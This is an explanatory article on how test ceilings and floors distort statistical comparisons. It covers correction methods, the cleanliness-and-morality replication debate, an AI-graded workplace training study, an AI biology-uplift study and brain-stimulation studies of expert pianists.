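The R package DACF corrects normally distributed scores that have a hard ceiling. For each group, it uses the share of people at the maximum to estimate the maximum's distance from the true mean. If 20% have the top mark, the maximum is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The package then calculates the mean and variance of the scores below the maximum. In a normal distribution cut off at that point, the remaining scores average 0.35 standard deviations below the true mean and have 58% of the true variance. If they have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 7.6, the corrected mean is about 73.5 and the corrected standard deviation about 10. Welch's t-test then compares the groups using the corrected means and variances.

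The package's developers compared this correction with three other methods in simulations with 25 to 500 people per group. The share of the untreated group at the ceiling was 10%, 20% or 30%. The treated group's standard deviation was either equal to the untreated group's or 1.5 times as large. The results below are for 200 people per group and a 20% ceiling. The true difference was half a standard deviation, and coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained it.

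| Method | False positives, equal spread | False positives, unequal spread | Coverage, equal spread | Coverage, unequal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as recorded | 4.4% | 33.3% | 57.2% | 0.9% |
| Top scores dropped | 4.0% | 93.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| Censored regression | 4.3% | 11.4% | 95.4% | 78.1% |
| DACF correction | 3.2% | 2.6% | 96.2% | 96.3% |

The false positives arise because the more varied group has more people far above the maximum, so the ceiling lowers its mean more. When both true means are zero, the ceiling lowers the recorded mean to −0.11 in the untreated group and −0.27 in the more varied one. An intervention that only made people more variable would seem to harm them, and a larger sample would make this false result more likely. Dropping the top scores was even worse. When the treated group was truly better by half a standard deviation but more varied, the average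 estimate of Cohen's d was slightly negative.

With equal spreads, the ordinary analysis of recorded scores gave a value of d only about 6% too low, although its intervals for the raw difference were poor. The DACF correction was the most accurate overall, but the main simulations used normal data, which suited it. Both it and censored regression did worse with skewed, lognormal data. No group had more than about 61% of its scores at the ceiling. If 98% of 200 people had the top mark, the correction would have to reconstruct the whole distribution from the four scores below the maximum.

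The developers also reviewed 96 psychology and education articles that mentioned ceiling or floor effects. Of the 33 that used t-tests, 19 treated scores at the ceiling or floor as true values and four discarded them. In a real data set of 473 adults who had tried to recall 12 words, all the other methods found a significant difference between middle-aged and older adults, but dropping the perfect scores removed it.

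### A treatment that seems to help only weak performers

An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on another, for example when a treatment helps weak performers more than strong ones. A ceiling can produce this pattern even if the treatment has the same effect on everyone's latent ability. In the following example, the treatment triples the odds of a correct answer in both groups.

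| Group | Correct without treatment | Correct with treatment | Gain in points | Log-odds without | Log-odds with | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak performers | 50% | 75% | 25 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Strong performers | 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 1.10 |

With 200 independent trials in each of the four conditions, the 18.6-point difference between these gains would have a standard error of 5.3 and be highly significant. On the logit scale, however, the interaction is zero. The weak performers do gain more correct answers, which may matter to someone deciding whom to treat, but the data don't show that the treatment improved the strong performers' ability any less.

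The logit scale is not uniquely correct either. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people seemed to forget faster in one condition than in another. He drew four possible curves linking the quality of the stored information to the chance of a correct answer. Forgetting was still faster in that condition under two of the curves, equally fast in both conditions under the third, and slower under the fourth. Psychologists call such an interaction removable because transforming the scale can make it disappear.

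If a treatment helps weak performers and harms strong ones, no stretching can remove the interaction, because the order of the scores changes. Loftus shows that if the curve only flattens towards the top, a larger gain in points among people who already score higher must reflect a larger latent gain, because a ceiling can only hide such an advantage.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. They classed only four as impossible to remove, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline, meaning that one group seemed to show no effect. The claim that an intervention helped weak performers but did nothing for strong ones is borderline in this sense. It depends on the true effect among strong performers being exactly zero, which is hard to establish near a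 ceiling because the test has so little power there.

None of the 14 introductory statistics textbooks they checked mentioned the problem. They also showed invented results to 100 psychology students and staff, and only four recognised that an interaction was removable. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, extend the warning to any two-by-two analysis of variance. Such an analysis tests two main effects and an interaction, and they consider the smallest of these three effects always uninterpretable.

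A sensible minimum is to report the interaction in both points and log-odds. If it appears on only one scale, a claim about latent ability needs independent evidence about the shape of the curve relating ability to scores. *The monotonic linear model* (2024) provides a formal test of whether a monotonic change of scale could remove an interaction. Splitting people by their own baseline scores also introduces regression to the mean, which a change of scale does not correct.

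### Controlling for a variable that has a ceiling

If a covariate (a variable the analyst adjusts for, such as earlier ability) has a ceiling, the adjustment is incomplete. In *Type I Error Inflation in the Presence of a Ceiling Effect*, Austin and Brunner (2003) simulated regressions in which the variable under test was unrelated to the outcome once the true covariate was held constant. In large samples, the false-positive rate of a test at the 5% level approached 100%.

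Suppose a researcher wants to know whether music lessons improve later exam results and adjusts for an earlier test on which half the children got full marks. Ability has a correlation of 0.5 with both lessons and exam results, and the lessons have no effect. Among the children with full marks, the abler ones still tend to have had more lessons and to do better in the exam. The regression can't adjust for this difference in ability because their test scores are identical, so the lessons appear to improve exam results. If all the variables are normally distributed apart from the ceiling, the false-positive rate is roughly 20% with 200 children, 75% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 5,000.

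Random assignment prevents this because it makes treatment unrelated to true ability. A ceiling on the baseline test then only makes the adjustment less effective at reducing noise. For observational studies, Austin and Brunner explored statistical remedies but concluded that it was best to build scales without ceilings.

A ceiling is one kind of measurement error in a covariate. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression when independent variables*, found unacceptably high false-positive rates with measurement error in general. They point to early analyses of Head Start, an American preschool programme, which adjusted for socioeconomic status and suggested that children in its summer-only version did worse on a test than children who had not attended at all. If measured status misses part of the children's disadvantage, the effect of that part can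 be wrongly attributed to the programme.

### Choosing an analysis

The choice of analysis method depends mainly on how the test produces its scores and on whether the research question is about scores or ability. The analyst should choose the method before seeing the results, report the share of each group at the maximum, and repeat the analysis with a second defensible method. If the two methods lead to different conclusions, the conclusion depends on an assumption that may not be testable with these data.

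| Situation | Reasonable analysis | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Only the recorded scores matter | Welch's t-test | Says little about ability |
| Any difference in the order of scores is of interest | Rank test | Unequal spreads can mislead it |
| Pass or fail | Logistic regression, or an exact test if failures are few | Percentage points and odds ratios can tell different stories |
| Number correct out of a fixed total | Beta-binomial model, with a rank test as a check | Can misstate the effect if the model is wrong |
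| Ratings with a few steps | Ordered logistic regression | Assumes the same latent shift across the scale |
| Continuous scores that approach a limit without reaching it | t-test on logits or logarithms | The transformation must match the scale |
| Continuous scores cut off by the instrument | Censored regression, or the DACF correction if spreads differ | Both assume normal latent scores |
| The performers have reached a real limit | Analyse the scores as they are | Censored regression would invent ability beyond the limit |
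| Nearly everyone at the instrument's maximum | Use a harder test | No analysis can recover what the test did not record |

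## Judging whether a ceiling explains a null result

A large share of top scores shows that a ceiling could have weakened an effect, but not that it caused a null result, because most ceilings shrink effects without removing them. A ceiling explains a null result only if it was strong enough to hide an effect of the size in dispute. An analyst can then conclude that there is evidence of no meaningful effect, that the test hid an effect, or that the study is inconclusive.

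### Cleanliness and moral judgement

In 2008, Simone Schnall and two colleagues reported that people judge wrongdoing less harshly when they feel clean. In their first experiment, 40 people unscrambled sentences containing either neutral words or words about cleanliness. They then rated how wrong six acts were, such as keeping the money in a lost wallet, from 0 (perfectly OK) to 9 (extremely wrong). In the second experiment, 43 people watched a disgusting film clip, and about half of them then washed their hands. Everyone then rated the same six acts from 1 to 7.

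Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments at Michigan State University with Schnall's materials. They preregistered their plan and recruited enough students for a 99% chance of detecting effects as large as the originals. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and positive values mean cleanliness made people's judgements less harsh.

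| Experiment | People | Effect | 95% interval | Answers at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, original | 40 | 0.60 | −0.04 to 1.23 | 22% |
| Words, replication | 208 | 0.01 | −0.26 to 0.28 | 39% |
| Hand-washing, original | 43 | 0.85 | 0.22 to 1.47 | 25% |
| Hand-washing, replication | 126 | −0.01 | −0.36 to 0.34 | 44% |

In *Clean Data*, Schnall attributed the replications' null results to a ceiling effect. About 41% of the answers in the replications were at the maximum, compared with about 23% in the originals. On a scale that stops at 9, someone whose judgment of an act drops from 11 to 10 would still circle 9 both times. She concluded that the replications "allow no conclusions" about whether her findings were reproducible.

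She also cited two other replications of the first experiment, which found effects of 0.47 and 0.48. In one of them, 26% of answers were at the maximum, close to the original figure. These results fit her explanation, but the studies were small. The one that found 0.47 had 60 participants, and its interval included zero.

Another possible explanation is that the original studies overestimated the effect. The first study had a p-value of .06. Replication Index's *Dr. Schnall's R-Index* (2014) calculates that an exact repeat with 40 people would reach significance only 46% of the time if the true effect were 0.60, and 9% of the time if it were 0.2.

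Schnall's main evidence was that, across the 24 dilemmas in the four experiments, those with more top ratings showed smaller effects (r = −.50). She calculated each effect by dividing the difference between the two group means by their sum. Simonsohn (2014), in *Ceiling Effects and Replications*, objected that dividing by a larger number gives a smaller result whether or not there is a ceiling. If cleanliness lowered every rating by one point, a drop from 3 to 2 would count as 0.20 and a drop from 9 to 8 as 0.06. When Simonsohn used plain differences instead, the association disappeared.

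The correlation also came entirely from the original experiments. In the replications it was .11, which Schnall attributed to high ratings on almost every dilemma. But Yarkoni (2014) pointed out in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)* that two of the replication items were far from the ceiling and still showed no effect.

The trolley problem, which concerns killing one person to save several, is the clearest case. The original experiment found an effect of 0.78 on this item, while the hand-washing replication found −0.08, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.27. A ceiling can't explain that difference, because the replicators' counts imply that at most three of the 126 people in the replication gave the item the top rating.

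Johnson and colleagues used a weaker test in their rejoinder, *Hunting for Artifacts*. They removed everyone who had given a dilemma the top rating, reanalysed the rest and again found nothing significant. They noted that almost all the remaining samples were still larger than the original ones. But deleting top scores shrinks a real effect as well as the sample. In Simonsohn's simulations, it could cut power from 50% to 20% whether or not there was a ceiling problem, so a null result after deletion is weak evidence about whether a ceiling hid an effect.

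Simonsohn instead compared cumulative distributions, which show the share of people at or below each score. A hard ceiling gives the maximum score to everyone who would have scored above it, but leaves the shares below it unchanged. In the earlier example where half the untreated group had the top mark, about 31% of that group and 24% of the treated group score more than half a standard deviation below the maximum, just as they would on a test without a ceiling. A general improvement hidden by the ceiling should therefore still appear as a gap between the two groups' distributions below the maximum.

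The original hand-washing data had such a gap, which was largest between ratings of 4 and 6. About 60% of the replication data lay in that range but showed no gap. This comparison doesn't require the ratings to follow a bell curve, but it could miss an effect confined to people near the top of the scale.

*Reanalyzing the Schnall/Johnson “cleanliness” data sets*, a post by the psychologist Felix Schönbrodt on the blog Nicebread, bears on whether a ceiling could explain the replication's null result. In the original word experiment, the groups differed most clearly among the harshest judges. At the 90th percentile of people's average ratings, the neutral group was 1.16 points harsher than the cleanliness group. In the replication, the difference at that percentile was 0.11 points and not significant, even though the percentile was about 7.8, which left these averages room to rise.

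However, average ratings can hide a ceiling. Someone who gives four acts a 9 and two acts a 3 has an average of 7, even though four of the six answers can't go higher. This weakens Yarkoni's argument that the averages showed no ceiling because most of them were well below the maximum.

His argument about sex differences is stronger. Women judged more harshly than men in both replications, by 0.41 and 0.69 standard deviations, as they had in the original experiments. The scales could therefore detect moderate differences between groups despite the ceiling. The sex difference was an unplanned positive control, but it doesn't show that the scales could have detected a much smaller effect.

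Several analysts also modelled the ceiling directly. Simonsohn's censored regressions gave effects less than a twentieth the size of the originals. Simkovic (2014) fitted an ordered logistic model in *Guess what?! Another Analysis of the Schnall-Johnson Data* and estimated a latent effect of 0.67 in the original word experiment and −0.02 in the replication (interval −0.22 to 0.19). His model treats the six answers from each person as independent, so that interval is probably too narrow. It also makes the original effect clearly significant, although the ordinary analysis gave p = .06.

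Simkovic's simulation is more useful because it estimates how much the ceiling could have reduced the effect. Several replication items were close enough to the ceiling to noticeably reduce the recorded effect. But even if every item had been as close as the worst one, the effect would have shrunk by only about half.

The psychologist R. Chris Fraley simulated the replication with the original effect and a similar ceiling. According to Šimkovic and Träuble, he found power of 70 to 84%, compared with the planned 99%. The ceiling therefore lowered power enough that a non-significant result alone would not have been very surprising, but a result this close to zero would have been. With 70% power, the average difference across studies would be about 2.5 standard errors. The difference in the word replication was 0.06 standard errors, and fewer than 1% of such studies would produce a result that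 low.

Schnall replied to Simonsohn that censored regression relies on assumptions and that with so many extreme scores "a null result remains inconclusive". She is right about the assumptions, but neither the cumulative distributions nor the trolley result depends on them. Whether the null result is inconclusive depends on the effect size in question.

### How large an effect the replication rules out

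An equivalence test starts with a margin, normally the smallest effect of interest. The analyst runs one test in each direction to see whether the data rule out an effect at least that large. If both tests rule it out, the analyst concludes that the true effect is smaller than the margin.

The word replication can be tested against a margin of 0.3 standard deviations. Its estimate is 0.01, and with groups of 102 and 106 people, the standard error is √(1/102 + 1/106) = 0.139.

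- The estimate is (0.30 − 0.01) / 0.139 = 2.1 standard errors below a softening of 0.3, which gives a one-sided p-value of .018.
- It is (0.30 + 0.01) / 0.139 = 2.2 standard errors away from a hardening of 0.3, which gives p = .013.

Both p-values are below .05, so the data support equivalence within 0.3. With a margin of 0.2, the first p-value rises to .085 and the test fails, so the study can't distinguish an effect of 0.2 from no effect. The 90% confidence interval, −0.22 to 0.24, leads to the same conclusions because it lies within ±0.3 but not within ±0.2. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error in one tail.

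This calculation concerns recorded ratings. A ceiling can make an equivalence test more likely to wrongly suggest that the underlying judgements are equivalent, so the margin needs adjusting. If the ceiling halved every effect, which is roughly the worst case in Simkovic's simulation, an underlying effect of 0.5 would appear as 0.25, which the 90% interval still just excludes. An underlying effect of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, which the interval does not exclude.

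The figure of 0.5 has some independent justification. Johnson and colleagues' estimate was significantly below 0.50, the effect size that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. The original study was therefore too small to reliably detect an effect of the size that the replication leaves possible.

A later online replication with 736 students gave an interval for the effect from −0.19 to 0.10, which excludes effects of 0.2 in either direction before adjusting for the ceiling. Schnall doubts that the sentence task works without an experimenter in the room, so only readers who accept the online version will find this result convincing.

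A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Unlike a p-value, it can provide evidence for no effect. In the word replication, the observed estimate is about 8,500 times more probable if the true effect is zero than if it is 0.6. But it is only 2.6 times more probable under zero than under 0.2, and 1.2 times more probable than under 0.1. The data strongly favour no effect over the original effect but can't distinguish no effect from a very small one.

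Researchers usually spread the alternative hypothesis over a range of effects instead of choosing one value. Nicebread reports a Bayes factor of 0.11 for this replication, so the data are about nine times more probable if there is no effect. Someone who began with even odds would then give a real effect a probability of 10%. The Bayes factor for the original experiment was 1.08, so those data hardly favoured either hypothesis.

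The result depends on the range of effect sizes chosen for the alternative hypothesis. Schönbrodt's alternative gives a 50% chance to effects larger than one standard deviation, which seems too high for a word puzzle. If half of the probability is instead on effects larger than 0.3 standard deviations, the replication favours no effect by only about three to one.

Maier and Bartoš note that the chance that a Bayes factor supports the correct hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate. Near a ceiling, this applies only to hypotheses about recorded scores, not about ability.

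The replications are evidence against effects as large as Schnall first reported, even after allowing generously for the ceiling. The two laboratory replications are inconclusive about effects of around 0.2.

### AI training with most documents at full marks

A ceiling can also come from a lenient grader. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. Half learned to treat Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, as a "thought partner", while the others received standard training in its features. Each person then wrote a response to concerns about AI's effects on privacy, jobs and energy use. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, marked the responses out of 20.

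Of the 210 submitted documents, 68% scored the maximum of 20. The partnership group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, and the planned analysis found no significant difference (p = .223). A simple calculation from the published means and standard deviations gives a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.2 to 1.8 points. The standard group's mean was only 2.7 points below the maximum, so the study couldn't rule out a gain of two-thirds of that distance.

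After seeing how many documents had full marks, the investigators compared the share of perfect scores, which was 77.0% in the partnership group and 61.8% in the standard group (odds ratio 2.07, 95% interval 1.12 to 3.83, p = .022). Pass-or-fail analysis is sensible for such data, but choosing the threshold after a null result gives analysts another chance to find an effect by luck.

Farach and colleagues tried other thresholds and found similar odds ratios at 19 and 18, but at 17 the odds ratio fell to 1.61 and was no longer significant. The agreement between 18 and 20 adds little evidence because only three of the 210 documents scored 18 or 19, so the analyses use almost the same data.

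Missing documents are a bigger problem. In the partnership group, 55% of people submitted nothing, compared with 37% in the standard group. Of the 194 people assigned to each group, 67 (35%) in the partnership group and 76 (39%) in the standard group produced a perfect document. The apparent benefit therefore exists only among people who submitted something, and weaker writers may have been more likely to drop out of one group than the other. When the investigators allowed for the worst cases of selective dropout, the effect on the share of perfect scores could be anywhere from −10 to +31 percentage points. The two groups also worked at different times of day.

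The ceiling probably came from the AI grader. Trained human graders scored 96 documents from this task and another one, on average 4.9 points lower than the AI grader did. If the gap was the same for this task alone, they would have given the average document about 13 out of 20. Many of the writers who got full marks from the AI grader probably had room to improve under human grading.

Only 48 of the human-marked documents came from this task. If they were split evenly between the groups, a comparison would have 80% power only for effects of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The human graders also agreed only modestly with one another. Blind human marking of all 210 documents could show whether the AI grader missed a difference between the groups, but it couldn't recover the missing documents. The result for the training is inconclusive, because there is good evidence of an instrument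 ceiling but not that it masked an effect.

### Laboratory novices near the floor

The same reasoning applies when almost everyone fails. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work that could have dangerous uses. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

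The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data were compatible with AI cutting completions by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

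The internet group had five completions (6.6%). The AI group would have needed 13 completions (17%) for a significant benefit on the study's one-sided test. If a doubling from 6.6% to 13% would matter for security, a null result on this outcome isn't evidence that there was no meaningful effect.

Cell culture was the only laboratory task reported to have enough successes to avoid a floor effect. On that task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it (one-sided p = .059). The difference was larger and significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but that comparison is less reliable because it selects people by what they did after random assignment.

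Hong and colleagues also measured how far people got. Completing all three tasks is a strict measure of success, since someone who fails at the last step counts the same as someone who never starts. They divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets far in a task counts at every step along the way. A model that took the order of the steps into account gave an 81 to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

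To gain power, the investigators then pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis. It estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The estimate suggests a modest benefit, but no benefit or some harm is still possible.

The floor may have hidden a real advantage, particularly if people who were further along would have finished with more time. Alternatively, AI may have helped with the early steps but not with the obstacles that stopped people later. For example, the models often gave incorrect sequences for DNA assembly. There is suggestive evidence that people progressed faster with AI, but it remains unclear whether AI affected how many finished.

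### A checklist for a null result near the maximum

The following order puts the cheap checks before the ones that need modelling. For a floor, the same steps apply with the scale reversed.

1. **Fix the smallest effect of interest before comparing the groups.** State whether it concerns recorded scores or ability. If it concerns recorded scores, the margin in step 8 needs no adjustment for the ceiling.

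2. **Look for other reasons for the null result.** Check whether people received the intervention, whether dropout differed between groups and whether the sample was large enough. A better test can't repair unequal dropout.

3. **Count the top scores for each item in the untreated group.** An average can hide items on which most people have no room to improve. Compare the counts with earlier studies if the dispute is about a failed replication.

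4. **Find out whether the limit is in the test or the performer.** Give some people harder items, or have stricter graders mark the same answers blind.

5. **Compare the groups where there is room to improve.** Use the cumulative distributions and the items with few top scores. If these show no difference, the ceiling is a poor explanation unless the intervention should help only the best performers.

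6. **Check whether the same test detected another difference of similar size.** The comparison should be one that earlier evidence gives good reason to expect. Detecting a much larger difference proves little.

7. **Simulate the smallest effect of interest on this test.** Add the effect to the untreated group's estimated ability, apply the observed ceiling and record both the power and the average difference in scores. Repeat the simulation with a different plausible shape for the ability distribution.

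8. **Run an equivalence test with the simulated difference as the margin.** In the example with half the untreated group at the maximum, a gain of 0.2 in ability calls for a margin of 0.092. If the intervention did nothing, 1,000 people per group would usually give a 90% interval of about ±0.04 and pass the test. A Bayes factor should use the same compressed scale for its alternative hypothesis.

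| Verdict | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Evidence of no meaningful effect | The 90% interval lies inside the adjusted margin, the result holds under more than one plausible model of the ceiling, and dropout or a failed intervention can't explain it |
| An effect hidden by the test | The original test shows little or no effect, but the intervention produces a clear gain on a measure with more headroom, which the investigators chose in advance or confirmed with new data |
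| Inconclusive | The data support neither of the other verdicts, even if there is an obvious ceiling or an analysis chosen afterwards is significant |

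## Brain stimulation in people who already perform well

When brain stimulation fails to help skilled people, researchers often suggest that they had already reached their limit. The best-developed case concerns expert pianists and transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), which passes a weak current, usually one or two milliamps, through the scalp between two electrodes. Brain cells generally become easier to excite under the positive electrode (the anode) and harder to excite under the negative one (the cathode), although the strength and duration of the current can reverse this. Most studies compare tDCS with a sham, a very brief or very weak current that feels similar.

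### Two studies of pianists

Furuya, Nitsche and colleagues (2013), in *Early optimization in finger dexterity of skilled pianists*, tested 12 pianists who had won prizes at national or international competitions. In each of three sessions, at least two weeks apart, the pianists practised a four-finger pattern with both hands for 24 minutes. During practice they received current over the motor cortex in one direction, in the opposite direction, or at a tenth of the strength as a sham. Before and after practising, they played the pattern in time with a metronome and tapped as fast as they could with one finger while the others held down the neighbouring keys.

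Stimulation brought no overall benefit, which the investigators took as a sign of a ceiling in the pianists' motor system. They had considered two possibilities in advance, that the pianists would be at a ceiling or that long training would have made their brains more adaptable. But their figures suggest that the pianists could still improve. Across the three conditions, the variability of the time between keystrokes in the practised pattern fell from about 11.0 to 10.1 milliseconds, and the overall test for a change with practice was highly significant. The investigators discounted this because follow-up comparisons found no differences. If the improvement is real, the pianists had some room to improve and stimulation did not help them do so, since variability fell at least as much with sham stimulation.

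The paper also reports that pianists who started lessons later gained more from stimulation. The evidence is three significant correlations out of 96, fewer than the roughly five expected by chance alone.

A second study, *Ceiling effects prevent further improvement of transcranial stimulation in skilled musicians* (Furuya, Klaus and colleagues, 2014), compared 13 pianists with 13 people who had never studied the piano. Everyone played a short pattern before and after sitting still for 15 minutes of stimulation. Before stimulation, the time between keystrokes varied by about 11 milliseconds among the pianists and about 30 among the untrained group.

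The untrained group improved in the hand opposite the anode. The pianists got worse in that hand compared with the sham, holding the keys down for longer and releasing them less evenly. The variability of the time between their keystrokes, the most familiar measure of even playing, did not differ significantly from the sham. The difference between the groups' responses to stimulation was highly significant on all three measures, which is much better evidence of a difference than finding an effect in one group and none in the other.

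The investigators expressed each change as a ratio to the first score, so an extra millisecond of variability counts as 9% for a typical pianist but only about 3% for an untrained person. They acknowledge that the two active electrode arrangements did not differ when compared directly, so the role of the current's direction is unclear. For the evenness of key release, the paper's results section assigns the arrangements to the opposite hands from those in Klaus (2018), *Auswirkungen transkranieller Gleichstrom-Stimulation (tDCS) auf feinmotorische Leistungen von Musikern und Nichtmusikern*, the doctoral thesis based on the same experiment. The thesis version fits the paper's conclusion.

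### Why a ceiling can't make people worse

An instrument ceiling, or limit in the test, can hide a gain or a loss, but it can't make a gain look like a loss. If Eve in the earlier tutoring example had dropped from being able to answer 12 questions to 11, she would still have scored 10 out of 10. A recorded fall that is too large for chance therefore means the pianists played worse. The piano recordings had no such ceiling anyway, because perfectly even playing would have a variability of zero and the pianists' was 11 milliseconds.

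A performance limit doesn't explain the result either. Having no room left to improve would explain why stimulation didn't help the pianists, but not why it made them worse. Furuya and colleagues suggest that extra excitation may disturb the finely tuned selection of muscles that pianists rely on, or that control may be best at an intermediate level of excitation, which the pianists had already reached. Both hypotheses are reasonable, but the word "ceiling" in the paper's title obscures them. *Effects of tDCS on Tactile Perception Depend on Tactile Expertise* also describes the pianists' deterioration as a sign of ceiling effects in tactile learning, although Furuya and colleagues' experiment measured finger movement.

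The deterioration may also be a chance result. In the 2013 study, key release in the practised pattern became more even with stimulation. With the anode on the left, its variability fell from about 17.5 to 15.2 milliseconds on average across the two hands, while with the sham it rose from about 15.7 to 17.1. The difference between conditions was also significant (p = .03), though it was one of many tests and the follow-up comparisons did not confirm it. The same laboratory therefore found opposite changes on the same measure in two small groups of pianists, although the experiments differed in tempo and in whether people practised during stimulation, so their results need not agree.

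### A robotic glove after practice stopped helping

Furuya's later work bears more directly on whether expert pianists can still improve. In *Surmounting the ceiling effect of motor expertise by novel sensory experience*, Furuya, Oku and colleagues (2025) used a hand exoskeleton, a motorised device that moves each finger separately while the wearer stays passive. heise online's *Hand exoskeleton lets pianists play fast piano pieces better* gives the total number of pianists as 118.

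In the first experiment, according to Shaw in *Serious Music*, 30 pianists spent two weeks practising a chord trill, a rapid alternation between two pairs of fingers, with the right hand. They improved by about a hundredth of a second per note and then levelled off. A device then moved half the pianists' fingers through the same trill at twice the speed they had practised, and opened and closed all the fingers together for the other half. Only the pianists who had felt the fast trill played it faster afterwards, and they were still faster the next day.

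The second experiment divided 60 pianists into five groups, which Science News Explores' *A robotic hand helps piano players’ fingers move faster* describes.

| What the group did after reaching a plateau | Faster afterwards? |
|---|---|
| Device moved the fingers in the trill pattern, fast | Yes, about 6% less time between keystrokes |
| Device moved the fingers in the trill pattern, slowly | No |
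| Device moved all the fingers together, fast | No |
| Continued to practise without the device | No |
| Rested | No |

The untrained left hand also sped up in the first group, so a simple loosening of the right hand is an unlikely explanation. A third experiment, with published data for 28 pianists, used magnetic pulses over the motor cortex to make the fingers twitch. The twitch pattern changed after the fast training, which suggests a change in how the brain coordinates the fingers.

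Press accounts differ on the size of the gain but agree on the direction of the effect and on which kind of training produced it. MusicRadar's *Could this robotic glove make you a better piano player* reports almost 30%. Shaw gives 0.05 seconds per note for the first experiment, which would equal 6% only if the notes were more than 0.8 seconds apart, far too slow for a trill.

Furuya and colleagues call this kind of plateau after long training a ceiling effect. But if another kind of training can raise a pianist's speed within half an hour, the plateau only showed the limit of what the earlier practice could achieve. A performer's true limit may be anywhere above that.

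The practice was also rather narrow. The pianists played ten-second bursts at a fixed tempo, 30 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon, for a total of ten minutes a day. Shaw suggests the improvement may have depended on these constraints. A freer routine, with some practice at higher speeds, might have gotten them past the same plateau without a robot.

This evidence weakens the argument that electrical stimulation failed because expert pianists could not improve. The 2013 study also measured finger speed, and attributing its null result to a performance limit requires evidence that the pianists had reached one. The evidence does not show that stimulation had an undetected benefit in the earlier experiments, which used different tasks.

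### A calculation champion and six mathematicians

Krause, Dresler and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroenhancement of High-Level Cognition*, tested G.M., a world champion in mental calculation. They applied random noise stimulation, a related technique in which the current fluctuates randomly, to both sides of the front of the brain. On each trial, G.M. saw a 100- or 120-digit product of 20 six-digit primes and had to find one of those primes.

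The investigators had predicted that stimulation would help, but it made no significant difference to his calculation times (p = .56). They suggested afterwards that enhancement may have an upper limit. The timing measure did not impose one, since a faster answer would have been recorded as a shorter time.

The experiment was too small to provide much evidence about a limit in G.M. himself. It produced six usable sessions over two days, with 35 analysed trials under stimulation and 41 under the sham. Even if every trial counted as independent, a comparison of this size has 80% power only for a change of at least about 0.65 standard deviations in his times. Real and sham sessions alternated, so after-effects could have carried over between them, and G.M. stopped during the eighth session because he could no longer concentrate. The paper reports that his accuracy fell by almost 11% with stimulation,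 which is hard to reconcile with its count of four wrong answers with stimulation and five without.

Krause and colleagues then gave six postgraduate students in mathematical subjects an easier task, with multiplication problems such as 669 × 86. The students answered 68.3% of the problems correctly with sham stimulation and 37.5% with real stimulation. Their sham score was about 32 points below the maximum, so they were not at the test's ceiling. One student scored only at the 68th percentile on a standard mathematics test, so it is doubtful that the group was at the limit of human ability.

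The size of the fall is also suspicious, because small studies reach significance only when the measured effect is large and so tend to exaggerate it. All six students solved fewer problems with stimulation, but with only six people, the study's test can't give a two-sided p-value below .03. The reported p = .046 for the percentage correct relies on a large-sample approximation, and the exact test gives about .06.

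Krause and colleagues interpret both results in terms of homeostasis, the idea that the brain counteracts excitation beyond a set point. On this theory, people who already function well may gain nothing from stimulation or may get worse. The theory could be right, but it is hard to test with performance scores alone because it is consistent with both the null result in G.M. and the decline among the students. A stronger test would measure excitability and predict beforehand whose performance will fall. They also note that two earlier studies, with 25 and 32 university students, found that random noise stimulation improved arithmetic learning. Those studies used higher frequencies over five days, so the settings may explain the different results just as well as the students' ability does.

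### Musicians who continued to improve

Researchers can check for a performance limit by seeing whether people improve with practice. Sánchez-Kuhn, Pérez-Fernández and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS)*, gave 19 musicians and 21 non-musicians real or sham stimulation while they learned to type five-digit sequences with the left hand. Participants trained for 20 minutes on each of three days and took further tests 20 minutes and eight days later. The score was the percentage of correct sequences divided by the average response time.

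Stimulation significantly helped the non-musicians on four of the five tests but did not significantly help the musicians on any. Sánchez-Kuhn and colleagues rejected a ceiling effect as the explanation because the musicians had improved throughout the three sessions. Musicians who received sham stimulation more than tripled their score, from 0.024 to 0.081, which left plenty of room for real stimulation to produce faster learning.

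This rules out a limit on that task for those musicians. It is weaker evidence about prize-winning pianists, because anyone who had played an instrument weekly for a year could qualify as a musician.

The data also raise doubts about whether the musicians responded differently at all. The table gives the average score with real stimulation minus the average with sham stimulation.

| Test | Musicians | Non-musicians |
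|---|---|---|
| Before stimulation | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| Session 1 | 0.003 | 0.010 (significant) |
| Session 2 | 0.000 | 0.013 (significant) |
| Session 3 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| 20 minutes later | 0.013 | 0.014 (significant) |
| Eight days later | 0.020 | 0.019 (significant) |

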